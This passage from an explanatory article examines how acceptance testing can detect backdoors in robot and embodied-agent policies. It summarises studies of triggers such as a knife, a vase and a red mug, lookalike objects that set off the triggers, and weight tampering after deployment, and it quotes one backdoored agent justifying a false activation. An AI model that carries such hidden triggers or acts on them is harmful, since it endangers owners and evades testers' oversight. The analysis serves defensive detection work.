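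The formula overstates the chance of finding the trigger because test runs are seldom independent. A mug left on the bench in the morning is there for every run until somebody takes it away. Two hundred runs over two days in one room may therefore be closer to two independent draws than to 200. If the trigger has a 0.5% chance of appearing in each draw, two draws give only about a 1% chance of encountering it.

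The tester also has to recognise that a backdoor caused the failure. If a policy without a backdoor fails 5% of the time, 200 runs will produce about ten ordinary failures, and an eleventh triggered by a mug won't stand out much. A tester who repeats each failed run without moving anything has a better chance of noticing, because a reliable backdoor will make the policy fail again, while an ordinary failure often won't recur.

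For a pose trigger, p is the share of normal starts that fall close enough to the trigger pose to activate it. Repeating acceptance tests is less useful for detecting a pose trigger than for detecting the mug, because untampered policies also fail from unusual starting poses, as Fei and colleagues found. A tester who sees the arm fail repeatedly from an odd pose therefore learns little without an untampered policy for comparison.

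### Lookalikes and absent triggers

The share p should also count anything the policy mistakes for the trigger. In 2024, Dao and colleagues tested a fake beard and sunglasses as triggers for a backdoor in face recognition. When the intended wearer put on similar objects instead, the beard lookalikes set off the backdoor 50.8% of the time and the sunglasses lookalikes 0.7%. When other people wore the real triggers, the classifier mistook them for the target 12.5% and 13.9% of the time. A change to the attack cut those two rates to 3.9% and 2.5% but had almost no effect on the lookalike rates. Dao and colleagues point out that innocent wearers could report the problem.

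*BEAT*, a study of embodied agents presented at ICLR 2026, used a knife as the trigger in one simulated household and a vase in another. For two open models, the attack's false triggering rate was 0% over 100 trigger-free scenarios in each household. Without the second of the attack's two training stages, the rate ranged from 7% to 81.3%.

Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. More importantly, these scenarios contained no knife or vase. The paper gives examples in which *BEAT*'s backdoor activated with only part of a vase in view, or with several vases of different appearance. Knives in places such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets activated it 92.3% of the time. This makes the attack robust, but it makes p the share of homes with any vase, or of kitchens with any knife in sight. A buyer who tried the agent in an ordinary kitchen would probably set off the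 backdoor on the first day. The agent may also explain its behavior, as it did in one false activation that the paper quotes: "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law."

*FlipVLA*, from November 2026, uses a much narrower trigger, a red mug. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that the tampered policy completed when the mug, or an object of the same colour or shape, was in view.

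| Object in view | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Red mug (the trigger) | 0–1.85% |
| Orange mug | 64.85–82.85% |
| Mugs of other colours | 80.55–99.10% |
| Red objects of other shapes | 81.25–100% |
| Blue mug with a red box or capsule | 94.44–95.37% |

With no extra object in view, the tampering lowered task success by at most 1.5 percentage points across two models and four sets of tasks. With harmless extra objects, it lowered average success by at most 6 points, but an orange mug could have a much larger effect. The original policy completed about 98% of tasks with harmless objects in view. In the worst case, the tampered policy completed about a third fewer when the object was an orange mug. The researchers suggest that orange is close enough to red to activate the backdoor by accident.

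An object that resembles the trigger can cause more test failures than the trigger itself. Suppose the trigger is a red mug, which appears in 0.01% of scenes and always causes a failure, while orange mugs appear in 1% of scenes and cause a failure a third of the time. The combined failure rate is about 0.34%, and the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 200 independent runs rises from 2% with red mugs alone to 49% with both.

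For *FlipVLA*, acceptance tests are also the earliest opportunity to find the backdoor. The attack alters a model's stored weights after training, so the demonstrations are all genuine and inspecting them would reveal nothing. Victims of *BEAT* are in much the same position, because the attacker trains the model and publishes only the finished version. If someone alters the weights after the robot has gone into service, the acceptance tests will have examined a policy that didn't yet contain the backdoor. The owner would then have to compare the weights in use with a trusted copy, a check that doesn't depend on what the trigger is.
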